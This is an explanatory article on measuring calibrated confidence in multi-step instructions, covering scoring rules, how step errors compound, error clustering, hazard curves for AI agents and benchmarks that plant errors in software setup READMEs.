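# Measuring confidence in multi-step instructions when small errors compound

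## What it means for confidence in a procedure to be calibrated

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for installation guides, laboratory protocols and directions for taking medicines, and then follow them. Each of these texts is a procedure, an ordered list of steps that a person or machine carries out to reach a stated result. One bad step can make the whole procedure fail, so it helps to know how likely the procedure is to work. The usual standard for judging such probabilities is calibration, which is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur.

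For example, a model might write a 20-step guide for moving a home weather station onto a new small computer while keeping the readings from past years. If each step is 98% likely to be right, the whole guide should get less than 98% confidence, because it has twenty chances to go wrong. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all twenty are right is about 67%. Nobody can test either number on this one guide, because it will either work or not. A test needs many guides with a probability attached to each, and people who follow them and record what happened.

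### Calibration and what it leaves out

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues, gives the standard definition of calibration: of all the predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. If 50 guides are each rated 80% likely to work, about 40 of them should work.

Suppose testers follow 100 guides like the weather-station one, and 70 of the guides work. Three people read the guides beforehand and estimated the probability that each would work. Ada gave every guide 70%. Ben gave 90% to 50 guides, of which 45 worked, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 worked. Cora sorted the guides into the same two groups as Ben but gave 99% to the first group and 80% to the second.

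| | Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% for all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 90% for 50, 50% for 50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Cora | 99% for 50, 80% for 50 | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.74 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. One computes it by grouping forecasts of similar confidence, finding the gap in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Cora's gaps are 9 and 30 percentage points, so her ECE is 0.195. Ada and Ben have no gaps.

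Yet Ada's forecast doesn't help anyone choose between two guides, because she has only stated the base rate, the share of all guides that work. A forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, another says 50% every day, and over time both are calibrated. Ada lacks resolution, the ability to separate guides that will work from those that won't. Statisticians have also called this sharpness or refinement, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

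Two of the measures in the table, the Brier score and AUROC, respond to resolution. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Ada's 0.70 is off by 0.30 for each guide that worked and by 0.70 for each that failed. Averaging the squares of these errors over 70 successes and 30 failures gives a score of 0.21. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen guide that worked was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen guide that failed, with ties counting half. All of Ada's comparisons are ties, so she scores 0.5, the same as chance. Ben and Cora both score 0.74 because AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, which Cora's overstatement does not change.

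Cora's Brier score is slightly worse than Ada's, although Cora plainly knows more. This can happen because the score combines two parts, which Foster and Hart separate. The calibration part is the squared gap between each stated figure and the actual success rate of the cases that received it, and the refinement part is the variation in outcomes among those cases. Ada's 0.21 is all refinement. Cora's 0.219 consists of 0.17 in refinement, the same as Ben's, and 0.049 for overstating. Cora could use a record of past results to correct her overstatement, replacing each 99% with 90% and each 80% with 50%, which would make her forecasts the same as Ben's. Changing Ada's single figure would not improve her score, because she has no calibration error to remove.

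Calibration is therefore the easier of the two qualities to achieve. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run whatever the weather, and they conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. Calibration still matters to anyone who acts on the number, since Cora's 80% would mislead a user about guides that fail half the time. But *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that more informative forecasts are also harder to keep calibrated.

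A low ECE can mislead in practice too. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 answers to science and arithmetic questions from up to 20 models. This evidence comes from question answering, where nobody had to carry anything out. In one comparison of two sets of confidence scores, the set with no meaningful relation to correctness had the lower ECE. When a model's confidence is high on nearly every answer, ECE reduces to the difference between that confidence and the model's overall accuracy. They advise using ECE only alongside calibration plots and other measures.

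Their warning matters most for single steps. If 98% of steps are right, a model that says 98% for every step has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0196, far below Ben's 0.17, even though it has not identified any of the bad steps. Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who judged the same items. Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how the analyst groups the predictions. According to Lin and colleagues, that choice can change which method ranks first.

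### Confidence in a step and confidence in the whole

Step confidence is the stated probability that one particular step is correct. Whole-procedure confidence is the stated probability that following every step gives the intended result. In the weather-station example, 98% is a step confidence and 67% is the whole-procedure confidence, and testing them takes different evidence. Lin and colleagues prove that a model's step confidences can be perfectly calibrated while the whole-task confidence computed from them is too high or too low.

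Confidence in a whole procedure matters most to the user, but it is harder to check than confidence in each step. To check step confidence, somebody has to judge every step, so a hundred 20-step guides yield 2,000 judgements, with about 40 wrong steps among them if the 98% is accurate. The same guides yield only a hundred outcomes for checking whole-procedure confidence, and somebody has to follow each guide to the end to get them. If the true success rate were 67%, chance alone could easily produce anything from 58 to 76 successes.

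The outcome also has to be judged by whether the task itself succeeded. Counting correct steps is a poor substitute, because a user who notices and corrects a faulty command may still end up with a working weather station. Confidence in the whole procedure can be restated after each step, and it then has to be calibrated separately at each point.

### When a step counts as correct

Suppose step 6 of the guide tells the user to erase the old memory card and prepare it for the new system. The instruction is accurate, and following it leaves the card blank and ready. But step 15 tells the user to copy the past readings from the old card, and step 6 has already erased the only copy.

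Whether step 6 is correct depends on the kind of label. Under a local label, a step is correct if it does its own job, whatever happens later, so step 6 passes. Under a survival label, a step is correct if the result can still be reached after it, so step 6 fails, because nothing the user does afterwards will bring the readings back. A reviewer who checks only whether each command does what it is supposed to do could pass all twenty steps of a guide that cannot succeed.

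Neither label is simply better. Anyone can apply a local label on the spot by looking at the card. Survival labels match the final result by definition, because the guide succeeds exactly when every step passes. But Lin and colleagues point out that whoever assigns a survival label must know whether any route to success remains, which is most of the information the confidence estimate was supposed to provide.

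Step 15 is hard to label as correct or incorrect, because its command is sound and would have worked if the card had still held the readings. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which concerns models that grade solutions step by step, avoids this problem by defining its labels by the position of the first error, on the grounds that a step's correctness may become ambiguous after that.

In mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one, researchers estimate a partial solution's chance of reaching the right answer by having a model finish it repeatedly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight attempts per partial solution. Their "hard" label counted a step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer, while their "soft" label recorded the share that did. *SCAN* (2025)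 raises the objection that such labels measure the finishing model's chance of success, since a capable model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a right one. The method is harder to apply to physical procedures, because nobody can erase the same card eight times. A claim that each step is "98% likely to be right" is therefore incomplete unless its author says which label the 98% refers to.

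### Errors that show and errors that last

Two steps labeled wrong can differ greatly in how much harm they do, depending on whether the user can see the error and whether the user can undo it. A silent error is a wrong step that produces no visible sign until later, if ever.

For software, GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes several kinds of error from one night. GitLab runs a service where programmers store and discuss code. While its engineers were repairing a lagging copy of the main database, they raised a setting and the database program failed to restart, reporting too many semaphores (a limited system resource). They lowered another setting and it started, so that error was visible and reversible. The daily backups had also been failing, because the backup job used version 9.2 of a tool on a version 9.6 database. It stopped with an error each time,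 but the mail system rejected the warning emails. This would have been easy to fix on any earlier day, but nobody knew about it until an engineer deleted data from the main database and the others looked for a backup. They recovered most of the data from a snapshot about six hours old, but lost whatever users had entered since then, including roughly 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

Whether an error is reversible can depend on when somebody finds it. In a laboratory, for example, a buffer solution (a liquid that holds acidity steady) looks normal even when its pH is wrong. Someone can detect the error with a meter and correct it with a little acid or alkali, if nobody has added the only sample yet.

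The medical example is the nasogastric tube, which carries liquid food through the nose to the stomach. Staff usually insert it without seeing where the tip goes, and *Fibre-optic, electronic pH test device compared with current NHS guidance* cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of insertions end in the lungs. A misplaced tube is easy to remove, but feeding through it can kill the patient. British guidance therefore puts a check between insertion and feeding, a point at which the user can observe whether things have gone right so far. Staff draw fluid up the tube and measure its acidity, and they may feed if the pH is 5.5 or lower. Otherwise the patient needs a chest X-ray. *Development and validation of ester impregnated pH strips* reports 95 feeding incidents between September 2011 and March 2016 despite these precautions, including 32 deaths. It also cites a study in which only 68% of stomach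 samples met the threshold, so many patients with correctly placed tubes still need an X-ray.

Safety engineers have terms for these distinctions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) defines a "critical step" as one that causes irreversible harm if performed improperly, and a "latent error" as one that stays hidden until an accident or a test reveals it. A probability of failure doesn't show whether an error can be undone or will stay hidden. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. These mistakes may be equally likely, but only opening the wrong file is easy to undo. Two guides that both deserve 67% confidence may also call for very different levels of care.

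### Where the failure comes from

A procedure can fail because the text is wrong, because the text is ambiguous, or because the user carries out a correct step badly. GitLab had all three problems that night. The backup job called the wrong version of its tool. The program for copying the database waits without printing anything until the main server starts sending, but neither GitLab's own instructions nor the official manual made this clear, so the engineers mistook this normal behaviour for a fault. One engineer then correctly tried to empty the database directory on the standby server but emptied it on the main one, stopping after a second or two with about 300 gigabytes gone. The Department of Energy handbook calls this a slip, a physical action different from the intended one.

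The damage ambiguity does is easiest to see on medicine labels. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies. In one, 77% of 326 parents who read "Give 1 dropperful by mouth twice daily" dosed the medicine incorrectly. In another, only 22% of 37 older patients said they would take four tablets in a day if the label read "Take one tablet every 6 hours".

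When people misunderstand an instruction, it is not always clear whether to blame the text or the reader. Terry Davis and colleagues interviewed 395 adults about five common prescription labels, as reported in HealthDay's *Prescription Labels Often Misunderstood by Patients*. Among patients with low literacy, 70.7% could correctly state the instruction "take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 34.7% could show how many pills that made in a day. A pharmacist would not find the instruction ambiguous. It seems fairest to treat ambiguity as a relation between a text and its likely readers, and to measure it by how many of those readers make mistakes.

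A writer's confidence, whether the writer is a person or a model, can fully account only for the chance that the text is wrong. It can account for ambiguity as far as the writer knows who will read the text and with what equipment, and better wording can remove much of that risk. For example, the studies in the review support stating times of day, such as "in the morning" and "at bedtime", instead of "twice daily". Confidence in the text cannot account for a particular user's slips. At best, the writer could report how often similar people slip, if anyone has counted. Whole-procedure confidence is defined as the chance of success when the user follows every step, so the weather station's 67% describes the guide, and the owner's own chance may be lower. Someone who slips on one step in a hundred, and never notices, would succeed about 55% of the time.

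This also complicates testing. A tester who records only whether the station works will count their own mistakes as faults in the guide. Having a machine run the commands exactly as printed avoids those mistakes, but it doesn't test whether a reader would misunderstand ambiguous instructions.

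## How step errors add up to failure of the whole

The 67% figure for the weather-station guide came from multiplying twenty step confidences. Engineers use the same rule, called Lusser's law after the engineer Robert Lusser, for machines that stop as soon as any one part fails. If the parts fail independently, the chance that the machine works is the product of the chances that its parts work. For example, a machine with two parts whose reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 has a reliability of 0.72, which is lower than that of either part.

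The law applies to a procedure if any wrong step ruins the result and errors in different steps are independent. Real procedures often break both conditions, because users repair some errors and errors tend to cluster. The product is still the natural place to start, since it shows how quickly small error rates compound.

### Multiplying the steps

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
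|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.774 | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| 98% | 0.904 | 0.668 | 0.364 |
| 99% | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.605 |
| 99.9% | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.951 |

Suppose each step of the weather-station guide is 98% reliable, but its writer believes each is 99% reliable. The writer then expects the whole guide to work with probability 0.818, when the true probability is 0.668. One percentage point of overconfidence per step has become fifteen points for the whole guide. The expected calibration error at the step level would be only 0.01, but the writer's estimate of the error rate per step is half the true rate.

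Overconfidence about the accuracy of each step is hard to catch by checking steps. If a writer believes 1% of steps are wrong but the true rate is 2%, a reviewer checking ten 20-step guides would expect to find four wrong steps instead of two. Either count could easily occur by chance at either error rate.

The calculation can also start from a target chance of success and give the number of steps allowed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that when each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 98% per step, a procedure can have 34 steps before its chance of success drops below one half. At 99% it can have 68. For a 90% chance of success, the limits are only five and ten steps. Sinha and colleagues stress the hopeful implication that halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps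 a model can manage. They assume that steps are independent and equally reliable and that nobody corrects errors, but their own experiments show that the reliability of a step changes along the way.

Steps are rarely equally reliable. If a guide has nineteen steps at 99.9% and one at 70%, the average is 98.4%. Twenty independent steps at that average would all succeed 72.5% of the time, but the actual chance of success is 68.7%. For a given average, the product is highest when all the steps are equal, so estimates based on average step accuracy will be somewhat too high even if the steps are independent.

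### Hazards make the product exact

Independence becomes unnecessary if one multiplies different numbers. The hazard of a step is the probability that it fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. If h₁ is the hazard of the first step, h₂ that of the second, and so on, the chance R that all n steps succeed is

R = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that every step in a guide is right equals the chance that the first step is right, multiplied by the chance that each later step is right given that all the steps before it are. This holds however the errors depend on one another. Suppose that of 1,000 guides, 20 have a wrong first step, and 49 of the other 980 have a wrong second step. That leaves 931 guides with no errors so far. Multiplying 980/1,000 by 931/980 gives the same share, 931/1,000, and every later step works the same way. Guides that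 have already failed drop out of the count, so any further errors in them don't matter.

A step's hazard can differ greatly from its overall error rate. Suppose the writer of the weather-station guide has the wrong computer in mind 2% of the time, and this mistake makes steps 3, 8 and 12 all wrong. Each of those steps is then right in 98% of guides, and multiplying the three rates gives 0.941. But if step 3 is right, steps 8 and 12 are right too, so their hazards are zero and the chance that all three are right is actually 0.98. A writer asked for a confidence in step 8 could reasonably answer 98% or 100%, depending on whether the question assumes step 3 is right.

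Hazards are harder to measure than overall error rates. If testers follow 100 guides with a constant hazard of 2% per step, only about 68 guides are still error-free when the testers reach step 20. They would expect one or two failures at that step, which is very little data for estimating a rate. Lin and colleagues therefore advise reporting results separately for each position along a task, with the number of cases behind each figure.

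### Why calibrated steps can give a miscalibrated whole

Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't show whether errors in different steps occur in the same guides. Lin and colleagues prove that this matters with an example in which one fair coin toss decides two steps. In the first version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In the second, one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so a confidence of 50% per step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two confidences gives 25%. Yet the whole task succeeds half the time in the first version and never in the second.

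In a real guide, the coin might be the operating system that the user happens to have. If half the users have the old version and half the new, two commands that both need the new version will work together or fail together. If one command needs the old version and the other needs the new, one of them always fails. (Survival labels would rule out this second case, because a first step that dooms the second already counts as wrong.)

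For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, which is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to succeed or fail together. If both steps are 90% reliable, the two square roots multiply to 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.045 to the product of 0.81, giving 0.855, and perfect correlation gives 0.90. Negative correlation can lower the chance that both succeed only slightly, to 0.80, because two steps that each fail 10% of the time can make at most 20% of the guides fail.

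The same reasoning applies to longer procedures. If each step is 98% reliable, a hundred 20-step guides contain about 40 wrong steps. If no guide has more than one, 40 guides fail and 60 work. If the errors are independent, some guides have two or more, and about 67 guides work. If all 40 errors fall in two guides, the other 98 work. The product rule gives 67%, which is near the bottom of this range. When 98% is the right figure for every step, multiplying can overstate a guide's reliability by at most seven percentage points, but it can understate it by more than thirty.

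Errors often cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a writer produces 20-step guides, half of them on familiar tasks and free of errors, and the other half with steps that are 96% reliable. Stating 98% confidence for every step is calibrated overall, and the product is 67%, but about 72% of the guides work. A writer who could tell the two kinds of guide apart would state 100% per step for one and 96% for the other, and the products, 100% and 44%, would both be correct. Better resolution at the step level removes this kind of clustering, but not the kind that occurs when one mistake causes another.

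Lin and colleagues also work out how large the error from clustering can be. For each step k, they compare its chance of success when everything before it has succeeded with its chance of success overall. The difference is

ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

where pₖ is the step's overall success rate, Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and success at everything before it. Adding up the sizes of these differences gives an upper limit on the gap between the product and the truth.

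The last factor makes weak correlations matter more as a procedure goes on. It is 0.23 when 95% of the guides are still sound, and 1 when only half are. When half are sound, a correlation of 0.1 raises a step's chance of success among the sound guides from 98% to 99.4%, which cuts its hazard from 2% to 0.6%. The upper limit is less helpful for long procedures. With twenty steps at 90% each, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

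### How much errors cluster in real runs

Few studies have measured this correlation, and Lin and colleagues found no measurements in the papers they surveyed apart from their own. In their first experiment, they gave the model Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics or trivia, and counted a chain as successful if all four answers were right. The model answered each chain either in one conversation or in four separate ones, with 150 chains for each combination of subject and conversation setup.

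Of the four combinations tested, only mathematics questions in a shared conversation showed a correlation distinguishable from zero. It was small, at 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159), and one such result in four tests could be luck. Weak correlation is also expected here, because no question depended on the answer to another.

The experiment also showed that overconfidence at the individual steps caused much more error than the multiplication rule did. In that same combination, the model's stated confidences multiplied to 0.84 on average, but only 42% of the chains succeeded. The product of the true step accuracies was 0.372, so overconfidence added 0.468 to the estimate, while ignoring the correlation lowered it by 0.048.

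Their second experiment is closer to a procedure because each action changes what the next one can achieve. It used ALFWorld, a simulated household where a program has to find and move objects. Qwen3.5-9B played 134 games several times each, for a total of 512 attempts of up to 50 steps, and Llama-3.1-8B did the same for 416 attempts. A planning program that comes with the simulation can compute the remaining steps to the goal from any position, so Lin and colleagues could label every step automatically. They compared repeated attempts at the same game so that differences in difficulty between games would not inflate the correlation.

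| A step counts as right if it... | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| does not move further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| is an action the simulation allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| makes progress towards the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

Errors clustered in every row, though the 0.021 could be due to chance. The size of the effect depends heavily on the label, so a single figure for the correlation between steps would mean little. Even under the most lenient label, clustering had a visible effect over many steps. For Qwen, the product of the step success rates was 49.0% at step 20, but 62.2% of the attempts had no wrong step by then. At step 50, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%.

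These experiments used small models in one simulated environment, and the models could see the results of earlier actions when choosing the next one. A model that writes a whole guide in advance gets no such feedback. Its errors may still cluster, because one false assumption about the user's equipment can affect many steps, but the experiments don't measure how often that happens.

### Errors that someone repairs

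The product rule assumes that every error is fatal. Suppose the user of the weather-station guide notices and repairs 80% of the wrong steps before they do any harm. The effective failure rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of a working station rises from 0.668 to 0.996²⁰, or about 0.92. The higher figure depends on this user's repairs, so confidence in the guide on its own should still be 67%.

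The 80% is an average, and it matters which errors users miss. If sixteen of the steps show every error immediately and the other four show none, users still catch 80% of the errors, and the chance of success is 0.98⁴, again about 0.92. But all the remaining risk comes from those four steps, so adding a check after them would help far more than improving the other sixteen.

Users can also introduce errors when they try to fix steps. If the same user ruins 1% of the correct steps by mistakenly "correcting" them, the failure rate per step is about 1.4%, and the chance of success drops to 0.76. Because correct steps are much more common than wrong ones, a small rate of false alarms undoes most of the benefit of catching real errors.

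The ALFWorld attempts show that correcting an error may not be enough for the task to succeed. In about 60% of the attempts that contained an error, the model later returned to a position at least as close to the goal as before its first mistake. Yet only 10% of Qwen's attempts with an error succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, since the models had used up their steps undoing the damage. A person following a laboratory protocol may face a similar limit if the sample spoils after an hour or the reagent is only enough for one attempt. An estimate of recovery therefore has to count only the repairs made in time for the whole task to succeed, which can be far fewer than all repairs.

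The models' stated confidence also gave little warning of errors. At the step where each attempt first went wrong, stated confidence in the action averaged about 85%.

### Whether the failure rate changes along the way

Assuming a constant hazard is convenient, but the risk of failure may rise or fall as a task goes on. The evidence on this comes from AI models carrying out tasks, not from people following written instructions, so it applies to written guides only by analogy.

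Sinha and colleagues designed a task whose steps are all equally easy. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would have been 86%.

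Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This could be because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the conversation history at rates they chose, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone accounts for some of the drop. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

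The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer in it was wrong. Deleting older turns from the conversation helped the other models, while telling them to check their earlier totals had mixed results. Self-conditioning disappeared in the reasoning models, and all of these models were from 2025, so it looks more like a feature of certain models than a general law about long tasks.

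Self-conditioning also affects the chance of a flawless run less than one might expect. It begins only after a mistake, and the hazard at each step counts only runs that have had no mistake so far. If the first error is fatal, later errors don't change the result. They do lower the average accuracy of later steps, so the product of those averages underestimates the chance of a flawless run. Self-conditioning matters more where recovery is possible, because a model that has just made an error is then less reliable when it needs to correct it.

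Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. To see whether something similar happens in more realistic tasks, they read failed attempts that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated online shop and 20% in a test for general-purpose assistants. They warn that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of opinion.

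#### Correct steps before the first error

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used a task more like a written procedure. They gave 15 models two starting numbers and 5 to 95 arithmetic steps, such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and asked for the final value. On average, 63% of first answers were right for 5-step procedures and 20% for 95-step ones.

For ten models that usually showed their working, Panda and colleagues also checked each intermediate value. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 88.8% in the shortest procedures to 28.4% in the longest, although the number of steps completed rose from about four out of five to about 27 out of 95. A constant error risk of roughly 4% per step would produce the 88.8%, and it would give about 25% for the longest procedures, close to the observed 28.4%. It would also explain why most models made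 their first error in the first 10% to 40% of the procedure, since a long procedure with the same risk at every step will usually go wrong well before its end.

With a constant hazard of 4% per step, only about 2% of the 95-step procedures would be free of error, but 20% of the final answers were right. One reason for the gap is that the averages combine very different models and operations. Models did much better at addition and subtraction than at multiplication and division, and strong models on the easier operations keep the average up at lengths where weaker models almost always fail. Another reason is that a wrong step does not always make the final answer wrong. For seven of the ten models, 12% to 20% of all examples had a correct answer despite an incorrect intermediate value.

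The average share of steps completed before the first error fell from 46.3% to 37.6% when a step could use values from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only the latest one. As procedures grew longer, a larger share of first errors came from losing track, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, although arithmetic slips remained the most common kind. Steps in practical guides also depend on earlier ones. In the weather-station guide, for example, step 15 needs the readings that step 6 erased. But Panda and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other kinds of task, and they did not test the leading commercial models.

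#### From a constant hazard to a falling one

The philosopher Toby Ord considered much longer tasks in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He drew on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which had given AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and compared their success with the time each task takes a skilled person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. Its chance of success would then decay exponentially with task length, with a half-life for each agent, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, as in Lusser's law.

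Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. With a constant hazard, it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, which is reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15. For 99% success, the tasks would have to be shorter than a minute, or about one seventieth of the half-life.

Gus Hamilton then reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

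exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

where s sets the scale and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit would have proved little, but k came out below 1 for every model. That persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard in February 2026. The values for AI models were mostly around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37.

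An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed on 6% of four-hour tasks if its hazard were constant, and on 20% if k were 0.6. With k at 0.6, however, it would do worse on tasks shorter than an hour. The longest task it could complete 99% of the time would take a person only 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard.

The average hazard can fall over time even if an agent doesn't become more careful as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 20 minutes, most of the riskier tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, although the risk within each task hasn't changed. Ord raised a similar possibility in 2025 to explain the human results, which pooled people of different ability. METR's data record whether an agent succeeded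 at a task, but not when it went wrong. The curve comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, which may differ in more than length. The result therefore doesn't contradict the falling accuracy that Sinha and colleagues saw when they tracked identical steps within a single task.

The choice of curve matters most where users need high reliability. METR fitted a log-logistic curve, which matches the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar at middling success rates, but the task length at which the Weibull gives 99% success is only one twentieth of the log-logistic's. With k at 0.6, on tasks where the log-logistic gives 99% success, the Weibull gives about 94%, or six times as many failures. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that the 99%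 figures are deeply uncertain.

The Weibull also seems unreliable at this extreme, because with the human value of k, a person who succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks lasting about 0.04 seconds, which is too short to be a task.

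## Finding wrong steps by running them: software setup

To estimate how often steps fail, we have to find out which steps were wrong. This is easiest for software setup, because a computer can carry out the whole procedure. Programmers usually share a project as a repository (a folder of code with its history), with a text file called the README that explains how to install it. A tester can open a container (an isolated imitation of a fresh computer, usually made with a program called Docker), run the README's commands in it and see whether the project works. The tester can then delete the container and repeat the test in a new one.

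The result is also fairly easy to judge. Each command returns an exit code, which is zero if it finished without an error, and many projects include tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. Most of the research studies AI agents, language models that can run commands and read the output. These agents usually start from READMEs written by people, so the results show how well agents cope with such instructions, and only indirectly how reliable a model's own guides are.

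### Planting errors and checking that they matter

A failed run shows that something in a guide is wrong, but not always which step. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, therefore planted the errors themselves. They had considered labelling the steps of existing READMEs but found it too laborious. Their benchmark, EnConda-Bench, began with 323 repositories. Annotators set projects up by hand and removed those with faulty READMEs, so that the remaining original READMEs could serve as correct answers.

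Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote faulty versions of each README. The models added two errors to each version and changed as little else as possible. For each error, they recorded which of six types it was, a description and the correct fix.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependency installation | The instructions leave out a package that the project needs |
| Command usage or syntax | A command has an invalid option |
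| File path or missing file | The instructions refer to a file that doesn't exist |
| Logical order | The user installs packages before creating the separate environment meant to hold them |
| Version compatibility | The README recommends Python 3.6, but the project needs 3.8 |
| Other | An essential explanation is missing |

Kuang and colleagues kept a planted error only if following the faulty README failed and repairing that one error got the setup past the affected step. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 mini turn each README into a script and ran the script in a container. If the project built and passed its test despite the error, they discarded the error. They avoided stronger models, which might have corrected the README without being asked.

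The second condition is needed because a setup can also fail because of the other planted error or a mistake by GPT-4.1 mini. After these runs, GPT-4.1 mini and then human reviewers checked that each error was visible in the README and had the right type and fix. The model and the reviewers agreed in 98.5% of cases. Of 1,772 faulty READMEs, 1,230 remained. Kuang and colleagues split and combined the errors in these to produce 4,201 READMEs containing 9,471 errors. Most of these READMEs had one or two errors.

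Running the instructions is a reliable way to label single steps, and researchers who plant errors in laboratory protocols can rarely confirm them this way. But the method discards many silent errors as harmless, such as a bad instruction that lets the project build and pass its test but causes trouble a month later. Every README in the collection also contains at least one error, so the collection can't show how often ordinary READMEs are wrong. A checker calibrated on it would probably be too pessimistic about ordinary guides.

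### Finding an error and fixing it

Each agent received a faulty README, the repository and a basic container. It had to name and describe the errors, suggest fixes and write a script to set up the project. GPT-4.1 mini compared the descriptions and fixes with the recorded answers. The script passed if the environment built, the test files ran correctly and the process exited normally.

The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4, first on its own and then inside four agent programs. SWE-agent and OpenHands are general coding agents, while Installamatic and Repo2Run specialise in setup.

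| Claude Sonnet 4 with... | Planted errors it identified by type | Reported errors that were correct | Correct descriptions | Correct fixes | Working setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent program | 80.6% | 37.1% | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| Installamatic | 75.3% | 41.9% | 50.7% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| SWE-agent | 85.6% | 46.4% | 52.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenHands | 87.5% | 48.0% | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
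| Repo2Run | 77.5% | 49.5% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Repo2Run also did best with the other three models, producing working setups in 17.8% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.2% with DeepSeek-V3 and 14.1% with GPT-4.1. It identified fewer errors than the general coding agents did but fixed more of them. It can undo a failed command and try another, which probably helps more with repair than with diagnosis.

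The agents raised many false alarms. GPT-4.1 on its own identified 90.6% of the planted errors, but only a third of its reports were correct. An agent that acted on every report would change many correct instructions. Most models reported too many dependency errors, and they often put errors they were unsure about under "other", which doesn't help someone fix a guide. They were better at recognising faulty commands than wrong file paths, which often can't be spotted without knowledge of the whole repository.

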